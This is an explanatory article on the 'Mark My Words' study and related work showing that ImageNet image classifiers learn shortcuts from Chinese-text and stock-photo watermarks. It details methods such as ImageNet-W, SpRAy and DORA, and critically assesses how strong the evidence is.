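# "Mark My Words": the 2023 study of watermarked images in ImageNet by Bykov, Müller and Höhne

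## What is the watermark problem in ImageNet, and does it change predictions?

In *Mark My Words* (2023), Bykov, Müller and Höhne tested 20 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and found that many of their neurons and output classes respond to Chinese text laid over a picture. They posted the paper as a preprint in March 2023 and presented it as a poster at a workshop on trustworthy machine learning at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference. Springer published a nine-page version in 2024 in the workshop proceedings of ECAI 2023, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

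A watermark here is visible text or a logo laid over a photograph, such as a seller's name, not a hidden mark that labels an AI-generated picture. Some ImageNet photographs carry watermarks, and in at least one class, "carton", they are common enough for a classifier to use them as a sign of the class. However, a neuron can respond to text without changing the model's predictions. The most direct evidence that watermarks do change predictions comes from a separate team, which built a test set called ImageNet-W to check for this effect.

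### How a classifier can come to depend on a watermark

The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them animals and everyday objects. A typical class has about 1,300 training photographs. Each class also has 50 photographs in the validation set, which researchers use to measure a model's accuracy on pictures it did not train on.

A classifier passes the pixels of a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, small units that each compute one number, the activation, from the numbers in the layer below. Bykov and colleagues use the word "representation" for the whole function that leads from an input picture to the activation of one neuron. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the output of that neuron is the class's logit, a raw score. If h₁ to hₙ are the activations just below the last layer, the carton logit is

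logit(carton) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where training sets the weights w and the offset b. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all 1,000 classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score.

Everything below the logits is the feature extractor. Features that separate 1,000 kinds of object tend to be useful for other pictures too, so engineers often keep the feature extractor of an ImageNet model and train only a new last layer for their own task. This is the simplest form of transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one dataset as the starting point for another task. It can also carry flaws from ImageNet into the new model. For example, if one of the h's responds to Chinese text, the new model will have that feature too.

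Training favors any feature that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to what the label means. A link between such an unrelated feature and the label in the training data is a spurious correlation, and a decision rule based on one is a shortcut. Bykov and colleagues cite medical examples, including pen marks on the skin in cancer detection and patient information on X-ray images in pneumonia detection. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do sums in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the people nearby and stopped tapping when their posture changed.

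### The carton photographs

ImageNet's carton class contains pictures of cardboard boxes. Many of the training photographs have a line of Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the characters name carton factories or a contact person at one. They conjecture that the correlation between cartons and this text already existed in pictures on the web before those pictures became training data. The characters are useful to a classifier because they look much the same from one photograph to the next, while boxes vary in shape, colour and surroundings. Heatmaps of the pixels behind a prediction showed that a trained network attends to the text.

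None of the 50 carton photographs in the validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50, a 2015 convolutional network still used as a baseline, classifies 76% of all validation pictures correctly but only 24 of the 50 cartons (48%). The low score alone is not evidence that the missing watermark matters, because boxes are plain and easy to confuse with other objects.

### ImageNet-W

To test for the shortcut directly, Li and colleagues, at Meta AI and the University of Rochester, made a second copy of the validation set with a watermark on every picture. They posted the work in December 2022 and published it at CVPR 2023, a leading computer-vision conference. Their watermark is 捷径捷径捷径, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, in white at about half transparency. On a 224 by 224 pixel picture, they used size 36 text, so the six characters span nearly the full width. They enlarged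 the text for models that take larger pictures. Each watermarked picture differs from its original only in the overlay, so any change in the model's prediction comes from the watermark.

The two main measures are the IN-W Gap and the Carton Gap. The IN-W Gap is accuracy on ImageNet-W minus accuracy on the clean validation set, over all 1,000 classes, and is negative when the watermark lowers accuracy. The Carton Gap is the same difference for the carton class alone, and is positive when the watermark helps the model recognise cartons. Both would be close to zero for a model unaffected by watermarks. A third measure is the average probability that each model gives to "carton" across the whole validation set. On clean images this is about 0.1%, as expected with 1,000 equally common classes.

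The table shows some of Li and colleagues' results. The gaps are in percentage points, as is the last column, which shows the rise in the average probability of "carton" over all pictures.

| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| RegNet (RG-32gf) | ImageNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | +3.74 |
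| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 | +0.35 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, zero-shot | OpenAI's web image–text pairs | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
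| CLIP, ViT-H/14, zero-shot | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |
| Published average, 19 models | | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

Adding a line of faint text lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, a loss of about a third of its correct answers. The average drop across all nineteen models is 10.7 points, but this depends on which models are included. The seven versions of ResNet-50 lose 19 points on average, while the other twelve models lose about 6. As models improve, the Carton Gap shrinks much less than the overall drop in accuracy. MAE, a large transformer trained only on ImageNet, loses just 3.5 points overall but still gains 30 points on cartons.

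Adding the watermark to validation photographs makes the classifier better at recognizing cartons because it learned two kinds of evidence for them in training, the box and the text. The clean validation photographs contain only the box, and the overlay adds the text. If the watermark adds 3 to the carton logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, the odds of "carton" against any other class rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. The model then correctly labels a carton it had narrowly mistaken for a printer, but it also labels a hen as a carton if it was not very confident in "hen".

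In examples from Li and colleagues, ResNet-50 mislabelled five carton photographs as a cradle, a paper towel, a printer, a wooden spoon and a modem, but got all five right when the watermark was added. It also correctly recognised a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark, then called each of them a carton when the watermark was added. Across the 50 carton photographs, the watermark raised the number of correct answers from 24 (48%) to 44 (88%), a Carton Gap of +40 percentage points.

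The Carton Gap is better evidence of a shortcut than a loss of accuracy is. Text across the middle of a picture hides part of the object, which could lower accuracy by itself, but hiding part of a box should not make it easier to recognise.

### How much of the drop comes from the carton shortcut?

Most of the accuracy ResNet-50 loses on watermarked images probably doesn't come from it switching to "carton". If it had confidently labelled every newly misclassified image "carton", the average probability of that class would have risen by about 27 percentage points, but it rose by only 7.6. Unless "carton" only narrowly beat the other classes, many of the errors went to other classes. For zero-shot CLIP, accuracy falls by about 4 points while the average "carton" probability hardly changes.

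Part of the remainder may come from damage to the picture, and part from other classes that respond to Chinese text, such as "monitor" and "broom". Bykov and colleagues suggest that the many sensitive logits they found could explain the average drop, which they give as 10.6%.

In a comparison of seven texts on ResNet-50, Arabic writing and the Chinese numerals from one to six do similar general harm, lowering overall accuracy by 7.8 and 6.1 points. But the Arabic raises carton accuracy by only 4 points, while the numerals raise it by 22. English text raises it by 4 or 8 points, Korean by 34 and Japanese by 18, although the Japanese text lowers overall accuracy by just 2.7. Li and colleagues conclude that a watermark's presence matters but its content does not. They are right about meaning, since the text "shortcut shortcut shortcut" has nothing to do with carton factories. But the look of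 the characters matters a great deal, and they acknowledge that the effect is stronger when the overlay resembles the dense characters on the training photographs.

ResNet-50's fall to 49.4% accuracy was measured with one text in one size and position, so it doesn't apply to watermarks in general. Li and colleagues chose that text for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect. In the same comparison, the six alternatives lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.7 to 12.3 points.

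### CLIP and the web

CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions from the web. In zero-shot use, it classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, with no training on ImageNet's labels, so it should not show a shortcut that exists only in ImageNet. Yet the zero-shot CLIP models gain between 12 and 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues also found watermarked carton photographs in LAION, the public collection of web images used to train several of these models. Adding more data from the web does not remove the correlation if it is present across the web.

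These counts are small, however. Each of the 50 carton photographs moves the Carton Gap by 2 points, so +12 to +16 is a net change of six to eight pictures, and all the models were tested on the same 50. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a later validation set with only ten cartons. With the watermark, ResNet-50 classified seven more of the ten correctly, and its overall accuracy drop, 26.1 points, was almost the same as on the original set. Two CLIP models gained none, and two larger ones gained two and three. The average probability of "carton" on those ten pictures rose for all four CLIP models, by between 4 and 19 points. ResNet-50 uses the shortcut beyond reasonable doubt, and CLIP likely does too, but much more weakly.

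### Newer models

All of these figures describe models that existed by early 2023. Developers do not routinely report ImageNet-W results alongside the older robustness tests. For example, *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a family of image models from Meta, compares models on seven further test sets for ImageNet classifiers, but not on ImageNet-W.

Two papers from 2026 use the idea of ImageNet-W, but neither measures the carton shortcut. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) took ten other ImageNet classes, including goldfish, pizza and church, and used their English names as watermarks. During training, they also put each class's name on its own pictures to make the classifier more sensitive to text. Misleading names then hurt the performance of classifiers built on CLIP and on SigLIP, a similar model trained on images and captions, but not of one built on DINOv2, which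 was trained on images without captions. This result fits the view that training on captions teaches a model to read. It doesn't directly apply to a model that never learned to read and has picked up Chinese characters as a texture.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a faint "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark. The watermark matched the type of bird 90% of the time, and the background matched it 95% of the time. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these pictures reached 98.9% accuracy on test pictures with the same correlations. Accuracy was 97.3% when only the watermark pointed to the wrong type, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did. So an ImageNet network readily learns a new watermark, but the drop in accuracy can be small unless a second cue is also wrong.

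## How were the watermark-detecting neurons found?

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues found the neurons by measuring how every neuron in a layer responded to pictures with and without added text. This was easy because they already knew what they were looking for. It had been harder to discover that Chinese text was a problem, which was done with two earlier methods. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups training pictures by the pixels that seem to have influenced the classifier, and it exposed the watermark in the carton class. Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis (DORA) searches a layer for neurons that behave unlike the others, and it doesn't need the training pictures.

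### Spectral Relevance Analysis and the carton class

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures, too many for a person to search for unknown flaws. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) narrowed the search with a trained classifier, the 2014 convolutional network VGG-16. For each training picture, they computed a heatmap showing how much each pixel contributed to the network's score for the correct class. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides that score among the neurons in the layer below the output according to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, which can be negative.

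SpRAy then clusters the roughly 1,300 heatmaps of a class. It links each heatmap to the ten most similar ones, comparing them pixel by pixel. A link has weight 1 if each heatmap is among the other's ten nearest, and 0.5 if this holds in only one direction. The weights form a matrix A, and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. SpRAy computes the eigenvectors of

L = D^(−1/2) (D − A) D^(−1/2)

that have the smallest eigenvalues. These give each heatmap new coordinates, in which closely linked heatmaps lie near each other, and a standard algorithm (k-means) splits them into clusters.

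To decide which of the 1,000 classes to inspect first, Anders and colleagues scored each class by how cleanly its clusters separate. "Laptop" scored highest, at 4.77, and "sliding door" lowest, at 0.41. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut, since the laptop cluster consisted of computer-drawn laptops in identical poses, which still show the right object. Carton, garbage truck and jigsaw puzzle do have real shortcuts, but none of them is among the seven top scorers that Anders and colleagues list. A person still has to look at the clusters and judge whether the shared feature belongs to the object.

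In the carton class, the heatmaps highlighted the Chinese characters and a small orange watermark at the bottom right, as did heatmaps from two other networks, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. A later version of the study describes the orange watermark as that of Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, and notes that it appears in many classes, which makes it a weaker clue to cartons. Other classes also had flaws. Many garbage trucks had a yellow watermark at the bottom left, some pictures of stoles had digitally rounded corners, and in the jigsaw class someone had pasted the outlines of puzzle pieces over ordinary photographs.

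SpRAy doesn't catch every affected picture, even in the carton class. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) used it to divide the carton heatmaps into four clusters, then checked how well the best cluster separated pictures with the Chinese text from those without. That cluster reached an AUC of 0.842, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own method, which first splits each heatmap into several components, reached 0.909. They expect a larger gap for marks that appear in different places in different pictures. This is plausible, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison treats the same logo in two different corners as two unrelated features. Anders and colleagues tried a distance that ignores position, but they found the clusters much harder to interpret and went back to the simpler distance.

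The method also needs pictures that contain the flaw. An engineer who downloads a trained network without its training data may have none.

### Does a highlighted watermark affect the prediction?

A heatmap may highlight a feature that has little effect on the model's answer. Anders and colleagues tested the effect of the suspicious features by adding them to pictures of other classes, usually 2,000 at a time. Two of three puzzle patterns raised the average probability of "jigsaw puzzle" by 0.84 and 0.95, but the third raised it by only 0.016. Rounded corners raised the probability of "stole" by 0.0004, although they moved it up 58 places on average in the ranking of classes. The grey border found on some mountain bike pictures moved "mountain bike" down 101 places. Anders and colleagues suggest this is because other classes, such as "espresso maker", have similar borders.

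A newer experiment gives a stronger reason for caution. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help identify the animal. In the third, no training picture had it. The networks from the first condition clearly used the watermark, because their AUC was 0.92 when the correlation held and 0.79 when it didn't.

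If heatmaps show what a network has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more for these networks than for the others. Clark and colleagues tried five heatmap methods, including two versions of LRP. In all three conditions, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. In a comparison of the first two conditions, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in this measure, while its presence in the test picture explained 61% to 70%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures. Chormai and colleagues also show that heatmaps can be deliberately manipulated.

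The experiment used a small two-class task and tested single heatmaps rather than clusters of them. Still, the carton heatmaps alone would be weak evidence that a network relies on Chinese text. Li and colleagues provided better evidence with ImageNet-W by showing that adding the text changes the predictions. SpRAy remains useful for finding features that a network might rely on. A tight cluster of watermarked cartons is informative about the dataset even if the network makes little use of the watermark.

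### How DORA works

In *DORA*, which has the same last author as *Mark My Words* (Höhne), Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) looked for flaws inside the network instead. They reasoned that most neurons in a late layer respond to parts of objects and scenes, so a neuron that responds to writing should stand out from its neighbours.

Bykov and colleagues first synthesised pictures that activate each neuron strongly. An optimiser starts from random noise, calculates which small changes would raise the neuron's activation, makes them, and repeats this several hundred times. On its own, this process often produces meaningless noise that still activates the neuron. To avoid this, they used Feature Visualization, a 2017 method that builds the picture from waves of different frequencies and randomly shifts, rotates or rescales it before each step. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they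 made five pictures for each of the 512 neurons just below the logits, or 2,560 in all.

Synthesised pictures can reveal features that no available photograph contains. For example, one neuron in a CLIP network responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most don't reveal this, but the synthesised pictures do.

Next, DORA feeds all the synthesised pictures back into the network and records how every neuron in the layer responds. The response vector rᵢ lists the average activation of each neuron on the pictures made for neuron i. In ResNet18 it has 512 entries. The distance between two neurons depends on the angle between their vectors:

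d(i, j) = √(1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / √2

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, about 0.71 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. The pictures made for A activate A at 4 and B at 1, and the pictures made for B do the reverse. The vectors are (4, 1) and (1, 4), so their cosine is 8/17 and d is about 0.51. If each neuron instead responds almost as strongly to the other's pictures as to its own, the vectors might be (4, 3) and (3, 4). The cosine is 24/25 and d is about 0.14, which suggests that A and B detect similar things.

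An algorithm called Local Outlier Factor then uses these distances to find unusual neurons. It compares how crowded the space is around each neuron with the crowding around its nearest neighbours (20 in the ResNet18 search). A neuron in a much emptier spot than its neighbours counts as an outlier. The user decides in advance what share of the layer to flag, so the algorithm returns some outliers even when nothing is wrong with the layer.

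Finally, a person looks at the pictures synthesised for the flagged neurons. If the pictures resemble writing, a separate test is needed to check whether the neurons respond to text. For this, Bykov and colleagues used a probing dataset of ordinary photographs, with and without random characters added, and calculated each neuron's AUC for telling the two apart.

### The neurons DORA found

In ResNet18, with the share set at 1%, the algorithm flagged six neurons. The pictures for one of them, neuron 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. On the probing dataset it had an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. The distances between neurons led to six others nearby (81, 129, 282, 347, 439 and 489) that also responded to the characters but that the algorithm had not flagged. Bykov and colleagues went through a million ImageNet training photographs and found watermarked ones among those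 that most activated these neurons.

They then gave the pictures synthesised for this group to the full classifier. Its most common predictions were "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". Pictures synthesised for the logits of these classes contained similar characters. This was an early sign that the problem affected more classes than "carton", though the evidence came only from one network and artificial pictures.

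"Mark My Words" examined a layer of 1,280 neurons in MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. The algorithm flagged 13 of them, and the pictures for four of these (397, 484, 806 and 1131) showed patterns like Chinese characters. Neighbouring neurons were also sensitive to Chinese text, and most of the sensitive neurons lay close together on a map of the layer.

In DenseNet121, the algorithm flagged ten of 1,024 neurons, including neuron 768, which detects Chinese characters. It flagged neuron 427, which detects Latin letters with an AUC of 0.84, only when Bykov and colleagues raised the share of neurons to be flagged from 1% to 3.5%, or 35 neurons. Both neurons still responded to text after the network was retrained on chest X-rays.

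At the 1% setting, Bykov and colleagues identified six of the 29 flagged neurons in the three networks as detectors of Chinese characters. That is a good result for a search with no specific target. But a strict setting can miss a real detector, as the Latin one shows.

Bykov and colleagues also used a version of the distance that replaces the synthesised pictures with the photographs that activate each neuron most. With it, they found that the logits for "broom" and "safe" in ResNet18 were close, although the objects look nothing alike. Four photographs activated both logits strongly, and the only thing they had in common was a watermark. Photographs are easier to interpret than synthesised patterns, but this method depends on having watermarked photographs in the dataset.

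### How well does DORA pick out unusual neurons?

To test DORA where they knew the right answer, Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of ordinary objects and ten classes of handwritten digits. They then checked whether five outlier-detection algorithms could pick out the ten digit logits from the distances alone. The table shows the AUC for Local Outlier Factor and the average AUC over all five algorithms. A pair-wise distance uses only the responses of the two neurons it compares, while a layer-wise distance uses the responses of the whole layer.

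| Distance | Uses photographs? | Local Outlier Factor | Average of five algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski (sum of differences in activation) | Yes | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation | Yes | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Yes | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| DORA's distance with photographs, pair-wise | Yes | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| DORA's distance with photographs, layer-wise | Yes | 0.96 | 0.87 |
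| DORA, pair-wise | No | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| DORA, layer-wise | No | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The search in ResNet18 used the layer-wise version with Local Outlier Factor. That combination scored 0.87, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the standard distances. But the layer-wise version's advantage depends on the algorithm, since its average over all five was 0.76, below the 0.80 of Pearson distance. The pair-wise version scored higher both with Local Outlier Factor and on average, and might have been the better choice for finding watermarks.

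The layer-wise version did better on another test, which compared distances between class logits with distances between the meanings of the class names. Across eight ImageNet networks, the average correlation was 0.40 for the layer-wise version and 0.35 for the pair-wise one. Pearson distance scored slightly higher, at 0.43, but it needs photographs, which DORA does not.

The digits are also easy to single out, because they are white shapes on a black background and differ from photographs of objects far more than a box with writing on it differs from a plain box. The test used one network's output layer, whereas the watermark detectors are in hidden layers, where neurons have no labels for what they should detect. The probing results are better evidence that DORA found real text detectors, but they can't show how many other kinds of flaw it missed.

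### Where the search can fail

The algorithm flags unusual neurons, which may be harmless. In one layer of a CLIP network, it flagged six of 2,048 neurons. The strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, which is odd for a late layer. The other five seemed to detect rare but natural things, and Bykov and colleagues couldn't conclude that any of them was undesirable. The algorithm did not flag five other neurons that respond to pornographic images, which the researchers found only by inspecting groups of neurons on a map of the layer.

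DORA also relies on bad neurons being rare. If many neurons in a layer respond to watermarks, they are no longer unusual, and an outlier search may miss all of them. This is a practical concern because *Mark My Words* later found that more than a quarter of one network's output classes were sensitive to Chinese text. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, averaging its responses can hide one of them. DORA can also miss a neuron whose activation falls when text appears, because it uses only the pictures that activate each neuron most.

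People can also misread the synthesised pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict a network's activations after seeing examples of what activates it. Synthesised examples helped them do well above chance, but natural photographs helped more. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects further criticism, including a 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues that found no evidence that synthesised pictures give people a better causal understanding of neurons than simpler alternatives. It also quotes a 2015 warning by Kriegeskorte that useful information may lie in combinations of neurons that are each only weakly active. A search for single unusual neurons could miss a watermark feature spread across neurons in this way.

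These problems matter less for neuron 154 and the others that passed the probing test, because that test doesn't depend on anyone interpreting a synthesised picture. They matter more for neurons that nobody tested because their pictures looked harmless. Once researchers know which artifact to look for, they can avoid skipping such neurons by probing the whole layer, as Bykov and colleagues did in *Mark My Words*.

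## Which classes respond to watermarks, and how strong is the evidence?

*Mark My Words* gives strong evidence that Chinese text changes the scores of many ImageNet classes besides "carton", in nearly all of the 20 networks that Bykov and colleagues probed. The evidence that networks depend on the text when they choose one of these classes is much weaker, except for "carton", because a class's score can rise a good deal without changing the network's answer.

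### How the study measured a response

Bykov and colleagues took a public set of 1,000 ImageNet sample pictures and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks. They then made four watermarked copies of each of the remaining 998. Each watermark is a random string of seven Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. The characters and letters were drawn from the 20 most common in each language. The text is in font size 30, at a random position fully inside the 224 by 224 pixel picture.

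They ran the pictures through 20 networks trained on ImageNet: 18 convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT and BEiT. In each network they recorded all 1,000 logits and every neuron in the layer just below. If a neuron produced a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture, they used the average.

"Mark My Words" scored each logit or neuron by its AUC, the chance that a random watermarked picture activates it more than a random clean one. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three clean pictures, and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1 on three watermarked ones. The 0.6 and 0.8 are each higher than two of the clean activations, and the 1.1 is higher than all three. The watermarked picture therefore has the higher activation in seven of the nine possible pairs of a watermarked and a clean picture, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

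If the two sets of numbers changed places, the AUC would be 2/9, or 0.22. The neuron would be just as good at telling the pictures apart, but the watermark would now lower its activation. Bykov and colleagues therefore also used a measure that ignores the direction, the differentiability

d = max(A, 1 − A)

where A is the AUC. Here d is 0.78 in both cases. A value of 0.5 means that the activation carries no information about the watermark, and 1 means that it separates the two sets perfectly.

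Each set has 998 pictures, so the AUC compares nearly a million pairs, and even a value of 0.55 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The baseline averages only about one picture per class, so nearly all the pictures used to score "broom", for example, show something else. A high AUC therefore means that text raises the "broom" logit on pictures of unrelated things.

### The classes that respond most

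Bykov and colleagues averaged each class's AUC over the 20 networks and ranked the classes separately for each script. The top classes for Chinese text had much higher averages than the top classes for Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. Besides "carton", they single out "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as affected by Chinese text.

This fits the early sign that Bykov and colleagues had found with DORA, but the new evidence comes from photographs and 20 networks instead of artificial pictures and one network. The 20 networks are not fully independent, since 13 are VGGs, DenseNets, or ResNets and their close variants, and all learned from ImageNet photographs. Their agreement still makes it unlikely that the response is an accident of one training run, and suggests that the dataset is the cause.

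The number of sensitive classes varies a lot between networks. It is highest in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, where Bykov and colleagues count 285 of the 1,000 classes as having a high degree of differentiability. Neither their main text nor the chart's caption gives the value of d at which they start counting. A cut-off of 0.6 would include classes that the watermark barely affects, while one of 0.9 would include only large effects. Without the cut-off, the figure of 285 is hard to interpret, and another team could not compare its own count with it. Bykov and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity is common to all the networks, but their results for the logits show it in "nearly all".

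The feature extractors have sensitive neurons too. Several networks, including DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, have at least a few neurons with d above 0.95. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, the watermark has to shift them by about 2.3 standard deviations to reach 0.95. These neurons clearly detect text, regardless of how the rest of the network uses them.

The logits for some classes fall when Chinese text appears in an image, which Bykov and colleagues say nobody had shown before. They describe these classes as detecting the absence of a watermark, but it is simpler to say that the text counts as evidence against the class. Training could easily produce this effect. Suppose a training image shows a carton with Chinese text, and the network gives some probability to "carton" and some to "crate". Training then raises the "carton" logit and lowers the "crate" logit. If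 photographs of crates rarely contain such text, the network can do both by giving the text feature a positive weight for "carton" and a negative weight for "crate". Bykov and colleagues did not test this explanation. The other three scripts produced much weaker falls, which suggests that the text does not lower the logits simply by hiding part of the picture.

### Does Chinese text have a larger effect because it covers more of the picture?

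The comparison between scripts isn't quite fair, because the Chinese strings cover about twice the area of those in Latin letters or digits. A Chinese character is about as wide as it is tall, so seven of them at font size 30 span about 210 of the picture's 224 pixels in width and cover around an eighth of its area. Latin letters and digits are roughly half as wide. Many of the Chinese characters also have more strokes than a letter. The Chinese strings have little room to move sideways, so their random position varies mostly vertically.

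Li and colleagues tried two better-matched texts on ResNet-50, the first twelve letters of the alphabet and the Chinese numerals 一二三四五六. The two strings are similar in width, and the six numerals are simple, with only 19 strokes in total. The strings reduce overall accuracy by similar amounts, but only the numerals help the model much in recognizing cartons.

So the area the watermark covers can't explain the "carton" response, at least in ResNet-50. Li and colleagues did not report the same comparison for "broom" or "safe", so the size of the text may still explain some of the difference between Chinese and Latin text for those classes in *Mark My Words*.

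The choice of characters could also have weakened the measured response, since Li and colleagues saw the strongest effect with dense characters. The most common Chinese characters include some very simple ones, such as 一 ("one"), a single horizontal line. Random strings of common characters may therefore resemble a seller's watermark less than the text in ImageNet-W does.

### Are responses to Latin text harmless?

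The classes that respond most to Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits include "web site" and "book jacket". Bykov and colleagues point out that these things naturally have writing on them, so text is a reasonable cue for recognizing them. They see no such justification for the classes that respond to Chinese characters, and conclude that only the Chinese response is clearly a Clever Hans effect.

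The argument works well for "broom" and less well for "monitor" and "carton", because screens and boxes often have writing on them. But such writing would not explain why Chinese characters have a much stronger effect than Latin letters. The argument is weaker in what it implies about Latin text, because a class unrelated to writing can pick up a Latin watermark from its training photographs, as "Granny Smith", a green apple, did.

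Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found this by asking what small change to a picture would make a classifier choose a different class. Their method starts from a picture x₀ and a target class k, and looks for the change δ that makes the probability of k as high as possible while keeping

(Σ |δᵢ|^1.5)^(1/1.5) ≤ 50

where δᵢ is the change to one colour value of one pixel. The exponent is a compromise. With an exponent of 1, the method changed a few isolated pixels to extreme colours, and with 2 it altered the background all over the picture. They used a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because an ordinary network can become confident in the new class without any change that a person would recognise.

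When the target was "Granny Smith", shapes like letters kept appearing in the altered pictures. Boreiko and colleagues then checked the class's 1,300 training photographs by hand and found watermarks on 90 of them, or 7%. Of these, 53 were from iStockphoto, which sells stock photographs. Several ImageNet classes contain watermarked pictures, but this seemed to be the only one with so many watermarks of a single kind. To test the effect, the researchers added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to other pictures. In one example, the network classified a picture as a bell pepper with 95% confidence, but classified it as "Granny Smith" with 65% confidence after the watermark was added.

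The table shows the results of adding the watermark to the whole test set. "Mark My Words" reports the class's precision (the share of pictures the network labels "Granny Smith" that really are) and recall (the share of real Granny Smiths that the network recognises). The counts below follow from those percentages, which fit a test set with 30 pictures per class.

| Model | Accuracy, all classes | Granny Smiths recognised, of 30 | Other pictures labelled "Granny Smith" |
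|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading changes | 57.5% → 50.4% | 22 → 21 | 14 → 27 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 28 → 25 | 3 → 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra pictures | 86.6% → 84.1% | 28 → 28 | 3 → 13 |

All three networks label more pictures of other things "Granny Smith" when the watermark is present. In ResNet-50, the precision of the class falls from 90% to 53%. Latin text can therefore be a shortcut, and a network can learn it without many watermarked photographs in the class. A test with random letters could easily miss this shortcut, because the networks may have learned the look of a particular logo. A list of the five most responsive classes would also leave out weaker shortcuts.

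However, the effect is small in absolute terms. ResNet-50 wrongly labels 19 more pictures "Granny Smith", out of about 30,000. Its accuracy on the same pictures falls by 13.7 points, or about 4,100 correct answers. Boreiko and colleagues attribute this fall to lines in the watermark that resemble parts of other objects, such as bows, safety pins and reels. If they are right, a class can respond to a watermark even when none of its training photographs has one. The same could be true of some classes that respond to Chinese text, such as "broom", because a broom's bristles also look like thin, dense strokes.

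The EfficientNet in the table was trained partly on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset. Boreiko and colleagues take its result as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same watermarks. They may be right, but the network was also trained on ImageNet's Granny Smith photographs, which could explain the result on their own.

### Why a response does not prove reliance

The effect of a rise in one logit depends on the other logits. Suppose a picture of a goldfish has a logit of 12 for "goldfish" and 2 for "monitor", and that adding Chinese text raises "monitor" to 5. If the text causes the same rise on every picture, the "monitor" logit could have an AUC close to 1. But the odds of "goldfish" against "monitor" only fall from about 22,000 to 1 to about 1,100 to 1, so the answer is still "goldfish". If the picture were blurred and "goldfish" had a logit of 4, the same rise would change the answer to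 "monitor".

In an extreme case, a watermark could produce high AUCs without changing the classifier's probabilities. If it added 3 to all 1,000 logits, every class would count as sensitive, but each probability would stay the same because the numerator and denominator of the softmax would both be multiplied by e³.

A count of sensitive logits can also overstate how many classes have a problem in their training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of the same hidden neurons, and few of the weights are exactly zero, so a single strong text detector affects nearly all 1,000 logits. If text raises that neuron's activation by 3, a class with a weight of 0.8 gains 2.4, a class with a weight of 0.3 gains 0.9, and a class with a weight of −0.2 loses 0.6. GoogLeNet's 285 sensitive classes may therefore come from a handful of neurons, and they are not evidence of 285 separate links between watermarks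 and labels.

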